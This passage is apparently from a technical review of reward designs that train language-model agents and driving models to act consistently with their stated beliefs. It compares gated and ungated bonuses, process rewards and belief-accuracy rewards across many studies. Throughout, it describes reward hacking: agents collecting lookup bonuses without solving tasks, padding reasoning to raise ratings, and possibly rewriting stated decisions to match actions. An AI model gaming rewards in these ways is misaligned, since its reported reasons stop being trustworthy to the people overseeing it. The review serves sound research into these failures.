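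| Without the success gate | 51.1% | 1.00 | 30.9% | 1.22 |

Without a consistency reward, the agent searched about two times per question, regardless of the question. With the gated reward, it searched 41% less on the easy questions and 14% less on the hard ones, with almost no loss of accuracy on either.

### Removing the gate

Qi and colleagues tested the effect of removing the gate, but only on the 3B model. When failed attempts also earned the consistency reward, accuracy fell from 41.7% to 39.6%, below the accuracy with no consistency reward. They don't state the formula for the ungated reward, but it is presumably the sum $O+\lambda C$.

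The ungated agent behaved much like the early-stopping agent in the earlier calculation. It averaged 1.00 searches per question on the three single-hop datasets and rarely searched a second time on the others. Accuracy suffered little where one search was enough, but it fell from 41.3% to 36.2% on HotpotQA and from 15.9% to 11.4% on MuSiQue.

It is unknown what happened to the agent's beliefs in this run. The agent may have acted against its beliefs after the first search, but it had little reason to, because the run rewarded consistency. More likely, its replies to the separate question drifted toward "Yes", which made stopping after one search consistent with those replies. Publishing the average belief score after the first search, with and without the gate, would settle this.

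The size of the effect is uncertain as well. In other runs, Qi and colleagues kept the gate and changed the weight:

| Gated weight $\lambda$ | Accuracy | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41.7% | 1.60 |
| 0.2 | 41.0% | 1.63 |
| 0.3 | 39.8% | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 41.6% | 1.54 |

The run at 0.3 looks almost as bad as the ungated one, and the run at 0.4 looks fine. Accuracy varied in a similarly irregular way with the margin, at 41.0% for a margin of 0.2, 39.9% for 0.4, 40.7% for 0.6 and 41.3% for 0.8. Neither pattern has an obvious explanation, so much of the variation may be chance differences between training runs. If so, the 2.1-point gap between one gated run and one ungated run is suggestive but could also be partly chance. The collapse to a single search is harder to attribute to chance, because the arithmetic predicts it and no gated run collapsed quite as far.

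### Paying for evidence in wrong answers

Other researchers have compared gated and ungated bonuses for qualities other than consistency between belief and action. In *LongTraceRL*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions from about 128,000 tokens of documents, most of them distractions. Each question has a known chain of eight steps, and at each step a sound solution has to identify an entity, such as a person or a place. In the bridge question, the engineer would be one of these entities. The bonus, which they call a rubric reward, is the share of these entities named in the response, divided by the highest share in the group.

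A correct response receives $0.7 + 0.3\,r$, where $r$ is the rubric reward, and an incorrect one receives nothing. Dividing by 0.7 gives the success gate with $\lambda\approx0.43$. In the ungated version, every response receives $0.7\,O+0.3\,r$. Lin and colleagues worry that a model rewarded this way would list entities from the documents without reasoning about them.

With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average score over five tests of long-document reasoning was 59.0 with the gate and 57.1 without it. Nearly all of the difference came from two tests. Removing the gate lowered the score from 41.8 to 37.0 on a test that asks expert-written questions about real documents, and from 45.8 to 40.5 on one that asks for a specific reply from a long dialogue. On a third test, the ungated version scored 1.4 points higher.

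The ungated bonus was still far better than none. Training on the same questions with only the outcome reward gave 53.7, barely above the untrained model's 53.3. Most of the gain therefore came from rewarding the evidence, and the gate added to it. The rubric weight mattered about as much as the gate, since a gated reward with a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.3 also scored 57.1.

During training, the ungated run had lower outcome and rubric rewards than the gated one, but a higher combined reward. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the rubric points given to wrong answers. Some of the difference in combined reward comes from the formulas alone. If half of the responses are correct and every response has a rubric reward of 0.6, the gated formula gives an average combined reward of 0.44 and the ungated formula 0.53, for identical behaviour. Combined rewards therefore can't be compared between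 runs with different formulas, which is another reason to plot success separately.

The lower rubric reward also fits poorly with the paper's explanation, because a model that had learned to list entities should have scored higher on the rubric. The ungated bonus may instead have done harm by making updates depend less on whether the answer was right.

The rubric reward also encouraged long responses in this experiment, and around step 120 many of them reached the 32,000-token limit before giving an answer. With the gate, an unfinished response earns nothing however many entities it mentions, and responses became shorter again.

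### When a gated bonus still fails

In *FrameThinker*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long videos. The model starts with a few frames spread across the video. On each turn it writes a thought, then requests more frames from a chosen stretch, looks up the frame number for a given time, or answers the question.

The first experiment added a bonus of 0.2 to any attempt that looked up a frame number, whether or not the answer was right, compared with a reward of 1 for a right answer. The agent's reasoning soon deteriorated. Asked about balloons that burst 22 seconds into a video, it looked up the same time three times in a row, kept rephrasing in its reasoning that it needed to understand the question, and then guessed. A bonus for requesting frames led it to put several requests into one turn.

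He and colleagues conclude that the agent had found an easy way to collect reward without solving the task. That explains why it ignored the question, but not why it repeated itself, since they describe the lookup bonus as the same for one lookup as for three. The repetition may be a sign of generally unstable training, and they had also left out the stabilising KL penalty.

Giving the bonus only for correct answers stopped the collapse but didn't make the agent's actions follow from its thoughts. In one attempt, the agent wrote that the event it was looking for was near frame 4974, but then asked for frames 1400 to 1500. Such an attempt received the full bonus whenever its answer was correct by luck.

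He and colleagues therefore added a filter that sets the total reward to 0 if an attempt fails any of three checks. The agent must not repeat an identical action. If it looks up a frame number, the frames it requests next must include that frame. The numbers in its action must also agree with the numbers in the thought before it. This last check is a consistency scorer in the sense used here, but it compares only numbers. They report that the filter raised accuracy and made the reasoning easier to follow. They also kept the filter running after training, when a failed check makes the agent abandon its search and answer directly.

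The final design gives the bonus only to successful attempts and applies a consistency filter to everything. It doesn't isolate the effect of limiting a consistency reward to successful attempts, because He and colleagues never rewarded consistency in wrong answers.

Gating the bonus on correctness does not guarantee stable training. In a further experiment, He and colleagues replaced the bonus with 0.2 for each extra turn, up to 0.6. When this was paid on every attempt, the number of turns rose until about step 270, when training collapsed. When it was paid only on correct answers, the same kind of collapse came at about step 170. The reward did not favour the collapsed behaviour, since the agent ended up taking fewer turns and so lost the bonus. A bound on $\lambda$ limits how bad a behaviour the reward can favour, but it does not prevent training from collapsing in this way.

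### Choosing attempts instead of paying a bonus

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a process reward model to choose which attempts the language model learns from, rather than to award a bonus. The process reward model is a network trained to rate each step of a mathematical solution. The method, PROF, makes eight attempts at each problem and keeps four, as close to two correct and two incorrect as possible. Among the correct attempts, it keeps those with the highest average rating. The language model then trains on the four attempts using ordinary GRPO, with rewards that depend only on the outcome.

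PROF has two versions, which differ in how they treat wrong attempts. One discards them at random, so the ratings matter only among correct attempts. The other also uses the ratings among wrong attempts, discarding those with the best-looking reasoning. Ye and colleagues compared both with plain GRPO and with a sum that adds the average rating to the outcome reward. These are average accuracies over five sets of mathematics problems:

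| | Outcome reward only | Rating added to the reward | Ratings select correct attempts | Ratings select both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

In all three models, adding the ratings to the reward did worse than ignoring them. The 7B model's responses also kept getting longer, filling with repetitive steps that raised the average rating. Selecting among correct attempts beat plain GRPO every time. PROF samples twice as many attempts as the GRPO runs in the table, but Ye and colleagues also found an advantage when both methods used the same amount of compute. Discarding attempts at random to balance correct and incorrect ones helped only slightly, so most of the benefit came from the ratings.

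Extending the selection to wrong attempts helped the 7B model and hurt the other two. This extension resembles a mild ungated bonus. A wrong attempt with good-looking reasoning gets no reward, but it avoids the negative advantage it would otherwise have received. When Ye and colleagues gave the ratings more influence, by choosing the four attempts from as many as sixteen, both versions at first improved and then got worse. The version that used ratings only among correct attempts got worse later, when the four were chosen from more than twelve. It was also slightly better when a weaker model supplied the ratings (51.0% against 50.5%).

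The ratings are noisy even among correct attempts. Claude, acting as a judge, found flawed reasoning in 26% of the untrained 7B model's correct answers. Discarding the lower-rated half of the correct answers removed 66% of the flawed ones, while discarding half at random would have removed 50%. The judge found flaws in 6% of the correct answers from the model trained with PROF and 8% of those from the model trained with plain GRPO.

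PROF's selection method would be easy to try with a consistency score, and it would be gentler than a filter on the reward. If an agent writes that it has enough information and the answer is Leeds, but then searches again and finds that it is York, this method would leave the attempt out of training. Training would then neither encourage nor discourage the useful second search.

### Fading the bonus out

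A designer can also give the bonus on every attempt at first and withdraw it later. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* tested this as a remedy in its video-editing study, where 44.1% of attempts had run out of room under a fixed process reward. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model learned four jobs in making film trailers: selecting shots, ordering them, cutting them to length, and adding sound and transitions. After training on the outcome alone, the model took more than 60 turns on average for the last job, called Fine Cut, and 30 to 40 for each of the others.

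One language model rated each turn, and a different one helped to grade the finished work on the two later jobs. The training signal for turn $t$ of attempt $i$ was

$$A_{i,t}=A_i^{\text{out}}+\lambda\,A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$$

where the first term compares the attempt's final score with the rest of its group, and the second compares the turn's rating with those of the same turn in the other attempts. In one run, $\lambda$ stayed at 0.5 for all 50 updates. In another, it stayed at 0.5 for 20 updates, fell to zero over the next ten, and remained there.

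The fixed weight scored worse than the outcome reward alone on every job except Fine Cut. Fading it out improved on the fixed weight for all four jobs, and the overall score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.447 against 0.413 for the outcome reward alone. Nearly all of that gain came from Fine Cut:

| Training | Fine Cut score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.152 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.201 |
| Fixed process weight | 0.239 |
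| Faded process weight | 0.293 |

The faded reward did no better than the outcome reward alone on selecting and cutting shots. Early process rewards thus seem to help mainly in long tasks where the final score gives little information about individual turns. A success gate is also least useful in those tasks, since successes are rare.

The timing of the decay matters, and a designer may need a trial run to find it. Here the bonus reached zero at update 30, just before the outcome reward began to fall in the fixed-weight run. The effect of fading also depends on how the two signals are combined. This study normalises each signal separately, so halving $\lambda$ halves the process reward's contribution. With a plain sum under GRPO, $\lambda$ cancels out in groups where every attempt fails, so fading would have no effect on those groups until the weight reached zero.

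Consistency may also fade after its reward ends. In the CLARITY experiments, Lin, Jiang and colleagues trained a model on legal questions and rewarded only the outcome, and its reasoning came to contradict its answers more often. If a consistency reward ends at update 30, the same could happen during the rest of training. This is harmless if consistency was only a means to better answers, but not if someone has to rely on the agent's stated reasons.

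### How much applies to consistency rewards

Three of these studies allow a direct comparison of average scores with no bonus, an ungated bonus, and a bonus or selection limited to successes:

| | What counts as good | No bonus | All attempts | Successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 3B | Acting on the measured belief | 41.9 | 39.6 | 41.7 |
| Lin and colleagues, 4B | Mentioning the right entities | 53.7 | 57.1 | 59.0 |
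| Ye and colleagues, 7B | Highly rated reasoning steps | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 |

In all three experiments, giving the bonus only for successes worked better than giving it for every attempt. Giving it for every attempt beat having no bonus in some experiments but not others, probably because the scores differ in how much they reveal about a failed attempt. In *LongTraceRL*, the designers know the right entities in advance, so a wrong answer that mentions six of the eight has found most of the evidence, and rewarding it teaches something useful. A consistency score can't distinguish an agent that followed a false belief from one with sound beliefs that failed for another reason. The case for limiting the bonus to successes should therefore be stronger for consistency than for evidence.

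In *ProcessThinker*, a process reward alone beat the outcome reward, but that process reward was itself computed from reaching correct answers, so it already depended on success. One common way to score a step like this is to finish the solution several times from that point and count how often the answer is right, as Ye and colleagues do to evaluate their trained models. In the bridge example, the step "enough, it is Leeds" would score close to zero, because nearly every continuation gives the wrong answer, Leeds. A consistency reward gives that same step full credit if the agent then answers. The *ProcessThinker* result therefore supports process rewards that measure progress toward a right answer, but it is not a reason to remove the success condition from process rewards that don't.

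MetaRAG is therefore the only one of these experiments that removes the gate from a reward for acting on a belief, and its measure of belief may understate the danger. The agent can't raise its score by writing a different belief, because what it writes isn't scored. If the belief were a written one, an ungated reward would also give a failing agent credit for claiming to know enough, and the damage could exceed the two points that Qi and colleagues found. The damage could also be smaller in a stronger model whose beliefs are seldom wrong, because consistent failures would be rare. The models in the table have 3 to 7 billion parameters, and none of the three studies counts how many failed attempts followed a false belief.

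## Experiments with driving models trained to act as they say

Unlike Qi and colleagues, researchers who train driving models score what the model writes. The model states a decision and earns a reward if its driving matches that decision. None of the driving rewards below uses a success gate.

### Two checks on every decision

These models take in camera images and the car's recent motion, write text that includes a decision, such as "slow down and keep left", and output a path. The path is usually a list of points for the car to pass through over the next few seconds. A program can check whether the path matches the decision by testing whether the points get closer together and shift to the left. It can also compare the path with the one a human driver took in the same recorded scene, usually by measuring the average distance between matching points, called the path error here. Some researchers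 also run the path in a simulator. A model is consistent but wrong when its path matches its stated decision but has a large path error.

In the poker experiments, models hardly ever contradicted a decision they had just written on its own line. Driving models do so more often, perhaps because turning "slow down and keep left" into coordinates is a separate task. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *DriveMA*. At a green light, their model wrote that it would accelerate, then output a path on which the car barely moved. The car had been almost stationary until then, and the path continued its earlier motion.

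Both checks are rough. "Slow down" fits many paths, including some that hit the car in front. The recorded drive shows only one acceptable path, so a safe alternative counts as an error. Mistakes also don't build up in most of these tests, because each scene starts from the recorded position.

### Better explanations, worse driving

In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a model to imitate recorded drives and written explanations of them, then trained it further with a form of GRPO. For one reward, a large reasoning model scored each explanation from 0 to 5 against a reference explanation. A rule assigned the consistency reward, giving 1 if the path matched both the speed and the steering described in the text, and 0 otherwise. Text with no recognisable decision also scored 0, so the model could not earn the reward by being vague.

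The researchers tested combinations of rewards on a version with 0.5 billion parameters:

| Training | Path error | Explanation score | Match between words and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + explanation reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + explanation and consistency rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + explanation, consistency and safety rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

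Rewarding only the explanations made them much better, but the path error grew and the paths matched the explanations less often. The algorithm reinforces every token of a high-scoring attempt, so it also reinforced whatever path followed a good explanation.

Adding the consistency reward raised the match from 0.53 to 0.85 and cut the path error from 2.19 to 1.92 metres. Neither reward compares the path with the recorded one, so the reduction in path error presumably came through the text. The explanation score depends partly on whether the text describes the human driver's decision, so training made the stated decisions more accurate, and the consistency reward made the paths follow them. In one example, the model wrote that the car should stop at a stop sign and then drive on. Before this training, the car stopped halfway and never moved again, but afterwards it completed the manoeuvre.

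The better match did not make the car safer around other road users. Close encounters rose slightly when the researchers added the consistency reward, and fell clearly only when they also penalised unsafe paths. They did not train a version on the consistency reward alone, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model follows its words more closely without the words improving.

### Rewarding the path but not the words

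A model can also earn a consistency reward by rewriting its decision to suit its path. Zheng and colleagues largely prevent this. Their model, which has 2 billion parameters, writes its decision in one turn and its path in the next, and each turn has its own reward and advantage. The decision earns a reward for matching the one implied by the recorded drive. The path earns

$$r_{\text{path}} = w_{\text{traj}}\,R_{\text{traj}} + w_{\text{cons}}\,R_{\text{cons}}$$

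where $R_{\text{traj}}$ measures the quality of the driving and $R_{\text{cons}}$ measures the agreement between the path and the decision. The consistency reward affects only the path's tokens, not the words.

For $R_{\text{traj}}$, they used a driving score based on paths that experts had rated, and trained on only 479 rated examples. They then tested the model on Waymo's collection of unusual driving scenes:

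| Rewards | Agreement | Driving score | Score on hardest scenes | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 91.31% | 7.893 | 7.189 | 2.774 |
| Path quality | 88.50% | 8.009 | 7.146 | 2.627 |
| Path quality, consistency | 98.80% | 8.052 | 7.029 | 2.674 |
| Path quality, correct decision | 91.32% | 8.038 | 7.018 | 2.646 |
| All three | 98.79% | 8.060 | 7.251 | 2.616 |

Rewarding only path quality improved the driving but slightly reduced agreement. Adding the consistency reward raised agreement from 88.5% to 98.8% and the driving score by about half a percent, but the path error and the score on the hardest scenes got slightly worse. When the model also earned a reward for a correct decision, adding the consistency reward improved all four measures.

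One would expect this if following the words helps only when the words are right, but the differences are too small to establish it. The scores on the hardest scenes are also erratic. Rewarding correct decisions without a consistency reward lowered them, and a model with 4 billion parameters scored 7.169, below the smaller model's 7.251. The table does clearly show that ten points of extra agreement neither helped nor harmed the driving much.

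Giving each turn its own reward did help. When Zheng and colleagues combined the same three rewards into one number for the whole attempt, as ordinary GRPO does, agreement was 95.95% and the driving score was 7.978.

### A tenth of the reward, or all of it

In *STEER* (2026), consistency is a small part of the reward. The model can either reason before it outputs a path or output the path directly, and the two options have different formulas:

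$$r_{\text{reason}} = 0.8\,P + 0.1\,F + 0.1\,C \qquad\qquad r_{\text{direct}} = 0.9\,P + 0.1\,F$$

$P$ is a driving score between 0 and 1 from a four-second simulation, $F$ is 1 if the output has the right format, and $C$ is 1 if the speed and direction in the reasoning match the path. A path that leaves the drivable area has $P=0$, but it still gets a reward of 0.2 if it matches the reasoning, compared with 0.1 for an equally bad path without reasoning.

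More generally, a consistent attempt with reasoning receives $0.1\,(1-P)$ more reward than a direct attempt that drives equally well. This difference is largest when the driving is worst, and is only about 0.01 at the scores this model usually reaches. The share of attempts with reasoning rose from 50% to 64% during training, but this may be because reasoning also led to slightly better driving.

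The model scored 91.2 out of 100 on the NAVSIM driving test, up from 86.5 before reinforcement learning. *STEER* includes no run without the consistency term and no measurement of agreement, so this result does not show whether the term helped.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made consistency the whole reward in *WorkDrive*, which trains an 8-billion-parameter model to drive through roadworks:

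$$R = F \times C$$

$F$ is again 1 if the format is right and 0 otherwise. The model writes one of five steering decisions, from a sharp left to a sharp right, and a program assigns the path to one of the same five categories based on its curve. $C$ is 1 if the categories match, 0.5 if only the direction matches, and 0 otherwise. The reward has no term for the outcome, so a model that writes "steer left" and steers left into a barrier gets the full reward.

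Such a reward looks dangerous, since Hu and colleagues' phone agent failed at nearly all ordinary steps after training on consistency alone. But the driving model mostly improved:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 80.2% | 100% |
| Path error, first 5 points | 0.72 pixels | 0.74 pixels |
| Path error, first 10 points | 3.52 pixels | 3.64 pixels |
| Path error, all 15 points | 11.01 pixels | 10.68 pixels |
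| Paths that hit an obstacle | 11.49% | 7.03% |

Jiang and colleagues trained three other versions on different explanations. In these versions too, the error over the full path fell, and the collision rate fell by 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points.

Jiang and colleagues argue that making the path carry out the stated decision improves the path when the decision is right. That is plausible, since the model had already learned its decisions from human drives, but the reward does not depend on whether a decision is right. Attempts whose words and path match may also tend to be better anyway, in which case rewarding the match indirectly favours good driving. A less welcome possibility is that the model learned to write "go straight" more often and drive a gentler path, since most mismatches before training paired a stated turn with a straight path.

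Counting how often the stated decision matched the human driver's, before and after training, would help separate these explanations. The training also made only a single pass through the data, at a low learning rate. A longer run would give the model more opportunity to exploit the reward.

### Checking the whole chain of reasoning

A path can match the final decision even if the reasoning before it misdescribes the road. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) therefore checked more than the last step in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*. Their model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names a decision and outputs a path. A critic called Pinocchio, a separate model with 4 billion parameters, estimates the probability that each of five pairs is consistent: image and description, description and justification, justification and decision, decision and path, and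 justification and path. The reward combines the logarithms of these probabilities with a penalty for path error:

$$r = -\text{path error} + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\log c_k$$

The reward also includes a term for the format. Since $\log c_k$ becomes very negative as $c_k$ approaches zero, one obvious contradiction can lower the reward more than several slight ones.

They compared this reward with four others, starting from the same model each time. One rewards only closeness to the correct path. Another has a judge compare the model's reasoning with an expert's, much as in *Alpamayo-R1*. A third rewards reasoning that makes the final answer predictable. The last is a swap test, which judges the reasoning by intervening on it with material from a store of earlier attempts, and so turns an intervention test into a reward. The researchers trained on American drives and tested on about 20,000 scenes from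 Germany:

| Reward | Path error | Overall consistency | Decision matches path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.12 | 27.7% | 60.1% |
| Correct path | 4.17 | 43.4% | 73.6% |
| Expert's reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% | 78.3% |
| Predictable answer | 5.55 | 25.0% | 51.6% |
| Swap test | 4.20 | 43.9% | 73.4% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% | 82.5% |

Rewarding the correct path improved the driving by about a third and also made the reasoning more consistent. In *DriveMA*, where agreement was already above 90%, the same kind of reward slightly reduced it. Pinocchio raised consistency much further, but its path error was about 4% higher than with the path reward alone. The result on American scenes was similar, with path error about 3% higher.

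The swap test did almost exactly as well as the plain path reward on both measures, so rewarding the influence of the reasoning seems to have added little. Rewarding reasoning that made the answer predictable did much worse. It barely improved the driving and left the model's words less consistent with its path than before.

The consistency figures favour Pinocchio somewhat, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both labelled its training examples and judged the final results. Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the pair. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that even full consistency wouldn't prove that the model used its reasoning.

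Foutter and colleagues argue that consistent reasoning matters most in rare situations, where the model has few similar drives to imitate. To test this, they used an image generator to add hazards such as a fire or a falling cyclist to 66 scenes. Gemini then judged whether the reasoning and the path responded properly. The path did so in 31.8% of scenes with Pinocchio, 24.2% with the path reward, and 15.4% with Alpamayo-1.5, a larger NVIDIA model. On the strictest measure, which requires the reasoning and path to respond together, the figures were 7.6%, 4.5% and 4.6%. The researchers describe Pinocchio's result as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo-1.5, but the difference is about five scenes against three.

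### When following the words improved the driving

In four of the studies, one can compare two models that differ mainly in whether training rewarded consistency. The effect on the path seems to depend on whether another reward already scored it:

| | Did another reward score the path? | Change in agreement | Change in path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alpamayo-R1* | No | +32 points | −12% |
| Jiang and colleagues | No | +20 points | −3% |
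| Zheng and colleagues, decision not rewarded | Yes | +10 points | +2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, decision rewarded | Yes | +7 points | −1% |
| Foutter and colleagues | Yes | +18 points | +4% |

When no other reward scored the path, the consistency reward indirectly rewarded good driving, because imitation or a separate reward had already made the model's stated decisions fairly good. When training rewarded the path directly, the consistency reward added little and sometimes conflicted slightly with the path reward. Five comparisons are too few to be sure of this pattern, especially as the last one adds checks on the whole chain of reasoning.

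A consistency reward is therefore unlikely to improve driving much if the designer can already score the driving itself. Its main benefit is that the model's words better predict what the car is about to do, which is useful to an engineer or a monitoring system. Safety still needs a separate reward and separate tests.

### Questions about causes

A model might also learn to match its words to its path without understanding the scene any better. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) built *CausalDriveBench* to test this understanding, with 7,285 questions about recorded street scenes. A model may have to identify which visible objects affect the car, or predict whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. The questions also include distractors, such as a parked van that is easy to see but doesn't affect the car.

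Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving models and three general ones. The best answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four of the thirteen did worse than random guessing. Accuracy on the questions did not correlate significantly with the accuracy of the models' paths. Driving models scored between 2 and 34 percentage points lower than general models built on the same language model. The researchers attribute this range to the mix of rewards in the later stages of training rather than to the models' size or architecture.

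A consistency reward could contribute to the problem. A rule that recognises only a fixed list of decisions favours short, formulaic text, and a model trained on it may get worse at discussing anything else in the scene. But comparing finished models can't establish this, because they also differ in their driving data, their imitation training and the length of their reinforcement learning, and ten models are too few to separate these influences. The gap between a driving model and a general model also includes everything the driving model lost before reinforcement learning began.

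A direct test would start by putting the causal questions to one driving model after imitation training. Researchers would then train several copies with the full reward and several without the consistency term, keeping the data, the number of updates and the other rewards the same. If both groups' scores on these questions fell equally, the consistency reward would not be the cause. If only the copies with the consistency term got worse, a further run could let the model phrase its decision freely and use a judge to compare it with the path. That would show whether the harm comes from requiring the decision and path to agree or from the fixed list of decisions.

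## Rewarding accurate beliefs as well as consistent actions

In the driving experiments, a consistency reward improved the paths most when other training had already made the stated decisions fairly good. A designer can aim for this directly by also rewarding accurate beliefs. The accuracy score has to depend on something outside the agent's text, such as later observations, the true state of a simulator, or a known answer. Otherwise the agent can raise the score by rewriting its statements.

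Suppose that the bridge agent has searched once, so "not enough" is the accurate belief. It gets $\lambda$ for acting consistently and $\mu$ for an accurate belief:

| After one search, the agent... | Consistency | Accuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "not enough", searches | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | $\lambda+\mu$ |
| Writes "not enough", answers | 0 | $\mu$ | $\mu$ |
| Writes "enough", answers | $\lambda$ | 0 | $\lambda$ |
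| Writes "enough", searches | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If $\mu\ge\lambda$, an agent that writes "not enough" and then answers can no longer gain by changing its statement instead of searching again.

### Checking beliefs against later observations

ReBel, Tang and colleagues' method, checks the agent's yes-or-no statements against what the agent sees next. One of their test environments is ALFWorld, a simulated house described in text, with tasks such as putting a clean mug in the coffee machine. On each turn, the agent writes its belief, a short thought and an action. The next prompt includes that belief and the new observation but not earlier observations, so the belief also serves as the agent's memory.

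The accuracy reward for a turn is the share of the agent's checkable statements that the next observation confirms. If that observation can settle two of five statements and confirms one, the reward is 0.5. When a later observation settles one of the other three, the credit goes to the turn on which the agent wrote that statement. ReBel adds this reward to the task reward on every attempt, successful or not.

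ReBel also changes which turns training compares. GiGPO compares turns taken in the same state, but an agent that sees only part of a house seldom meets the same state twice, so many turns have nothing to be compared with. ReBel instead compares turns on which the agent stated the same belief. For each turn, it adds up the rewards from that turn onward, giving later ones less weight, and normalises the total $G_{i,t}$ within the group:

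$$A_{i,t}=A_i^{\text{out}}+0.5\,\frac{G_{i,t}-\text{mean}(G)}{\text{std}(G)}$$

The first term is the ordinary advantage for the whole attempt. If the agent believes it is holding a dirty mug at some turn in each of two attempts, and it goes to the sink in one but opens the fridge in the other, the second term shows which action worked better given that belief.

However, this comparison is never between different beliefs. Suppose the belief "the key is in the box" is wrong in every attempt where the agent writes it, and the next observation shows this each time. All these turns lose the same accuracy reward, so subtracting the group's mean cancels the loss. The loss still counts against earlier turns, because their totals include it.

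Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The WebShop score gives partial credit for a purchase that meets some of the customer's requirements.

| | ALFWorld success | WebShop success | WebShop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 75.8 |
| GiGPO, without dividing by the standard deviation | 86.1% | 67.4% | 83.5 |
| ReBel | 93.2% | 75.1% | 79.8 |

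ReBel bought exactly the right product most often, but its average score was lower than GiGPO's. The researchers first trained ReBel to imitate several hundred expert attempts, but this head start doesn't seem to explain its lead. Imitation alone gave 3.6% success on ALFWorld, and GRPO reached only 60.9% from the same starting point.

Having the agent write a structured belief raised that 60.9% to 78.1%. Then adding grouping by belief raised it to 93.0%, and adding the accuracy reward raised it to 96.9%. The accuracy reward's 3.9 points amount to five of the 128 test tasks. The researchers give no spread for these figures, but the full method averaged 93.2% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. That average is about the same as the 93.0% without the accuracy reward, so most of ReBel's gain seems to come from writing beliefs and grouping by them.

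### What later observations can't settle

A false belief doesn't lower the agent's reward if the agent never sees evidence against it. For example, an agent that wrongly believes a drawer is empty has no reason to open it, so acting on the belief keeps the agent from correcting it. An agent could also raise its accuracy by choosing actions with predictable results, such as looking again into a cupboard it has just opened. This didn't visibly happen in ALFWorld, where attempts shortened from about 30 steps to about 9 during training.

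Premature answers are a bigger problem for ReBel's accuracy reward, because answering ends the attempt and leaves no later observation to check the belief against. The reward therefore doesn't address premature answering, the failure that consistency rewards are most often meant to correct, and the designer needs other evidence of whether the agent had enough information to answer.

It also matters which statements the reward scores. In one attempt shown by Tang and colleagues, the agent also predicted in free text what it would see after each action. Only one of seven predictions fully matched the next observation. At the sink, it expected apples, forks and a potato, but found a glass bottle and a spatula. It still finished the task in eight steps because it kept track of the mug, and the other objects didn't matter. A reward that counted every prediction equally would have given this successful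 attempt a low accuracy score.

### Checking claims against the true state

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) scored an agent's beliefs in text-based games against the simulator's data, which include the contents of drawers the agent never opens. It trained two copies of the same language model, one as a belief model and the other as a policy model. The belief model reads the goal, the previous belief and the newest observation, then writes a list of claims. Each claim carries one of seven certainty labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. The policy model chooses an action based on the goal, this list and the newest observation, without the rest of the history.

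The policy model's only reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It gets no credit for following the belief, but it has little else to go on. The belief model has its own reward, made from five signals:

| Signal | How it is calculated |
|---|---|
| Tracking, $T$ | Share of new facts that the belief records, times the share of its claims that are not out of date |
| Correctness, $K$ | Share of checkable claims that are true, with half credit if the certainty label is badly wrong |
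| Diversity, $D$ | How evenly the claims are spread over the seven labels |
| Success, $S$ | $\gamma^t$ if the attempt succeeds, otherwise 0 |
| Format, $F$ | 0 if the output breaks the required structure |

$$R=F\times\tfrac14\,(T+K+D+S)$$

A judge model calculates the tracking and correctness signals, using the game's true state to judge correctness. Suppose an observation reveals four new facts, the belief records three of them, and one of the belief's eight claims is out of date. Then $T=\tfrac34\times\tfrac78\approx0.66$. If five claims are true and well labelled, two are true but badly labelled, and one is false, then $K=6/8=0.75$. With $D=0.6$, the belief earns about 0.50 in a failed attempt and up to 0.75 in a successful one.

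The reward therefore averages success with other terms and does not require it. This is easier to defend than an ungated consistency reward, because the judge has checked the claims and an accurate belief is worth reinforcing even if the policy model did not use it well. But the format signal multiplies everything else, so a badly structured belief gets no reward, however accurate it is.

Singh and colleagues trained on Quest, a game about finding and using objects in several rooms. They tested on harder Quest games and on two other kinds of game, Treasure and Cooking. With a 3-billion-parameter model, Agent-BRACE averaged 72.8% success, compared with 58.3% for a model trained with PPO on the outcome alone. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the averages were 79.3% and 74.0%. The outcome-only model did better at Cooking, however, with 75.5% compared with 69.0%.

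The versions of the 4-billion-parameter model show where the gain came from:

| | Quest | Treasure | Cooking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five signals | 88.0% | 81.0% | 69.0% | 79.3% |
| Without tracking and correctness | 72.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% | 75.3% |
| Success signal only | 59.5% | 64.5% | 58.5% | 60.8% |
| Two certainty labels instead of seven | 79.0% | 69.0% | 48.0% | 65.3% |
| Belief model left untrained | 77.5% | 57.0% | 35.5% | 56.7% |

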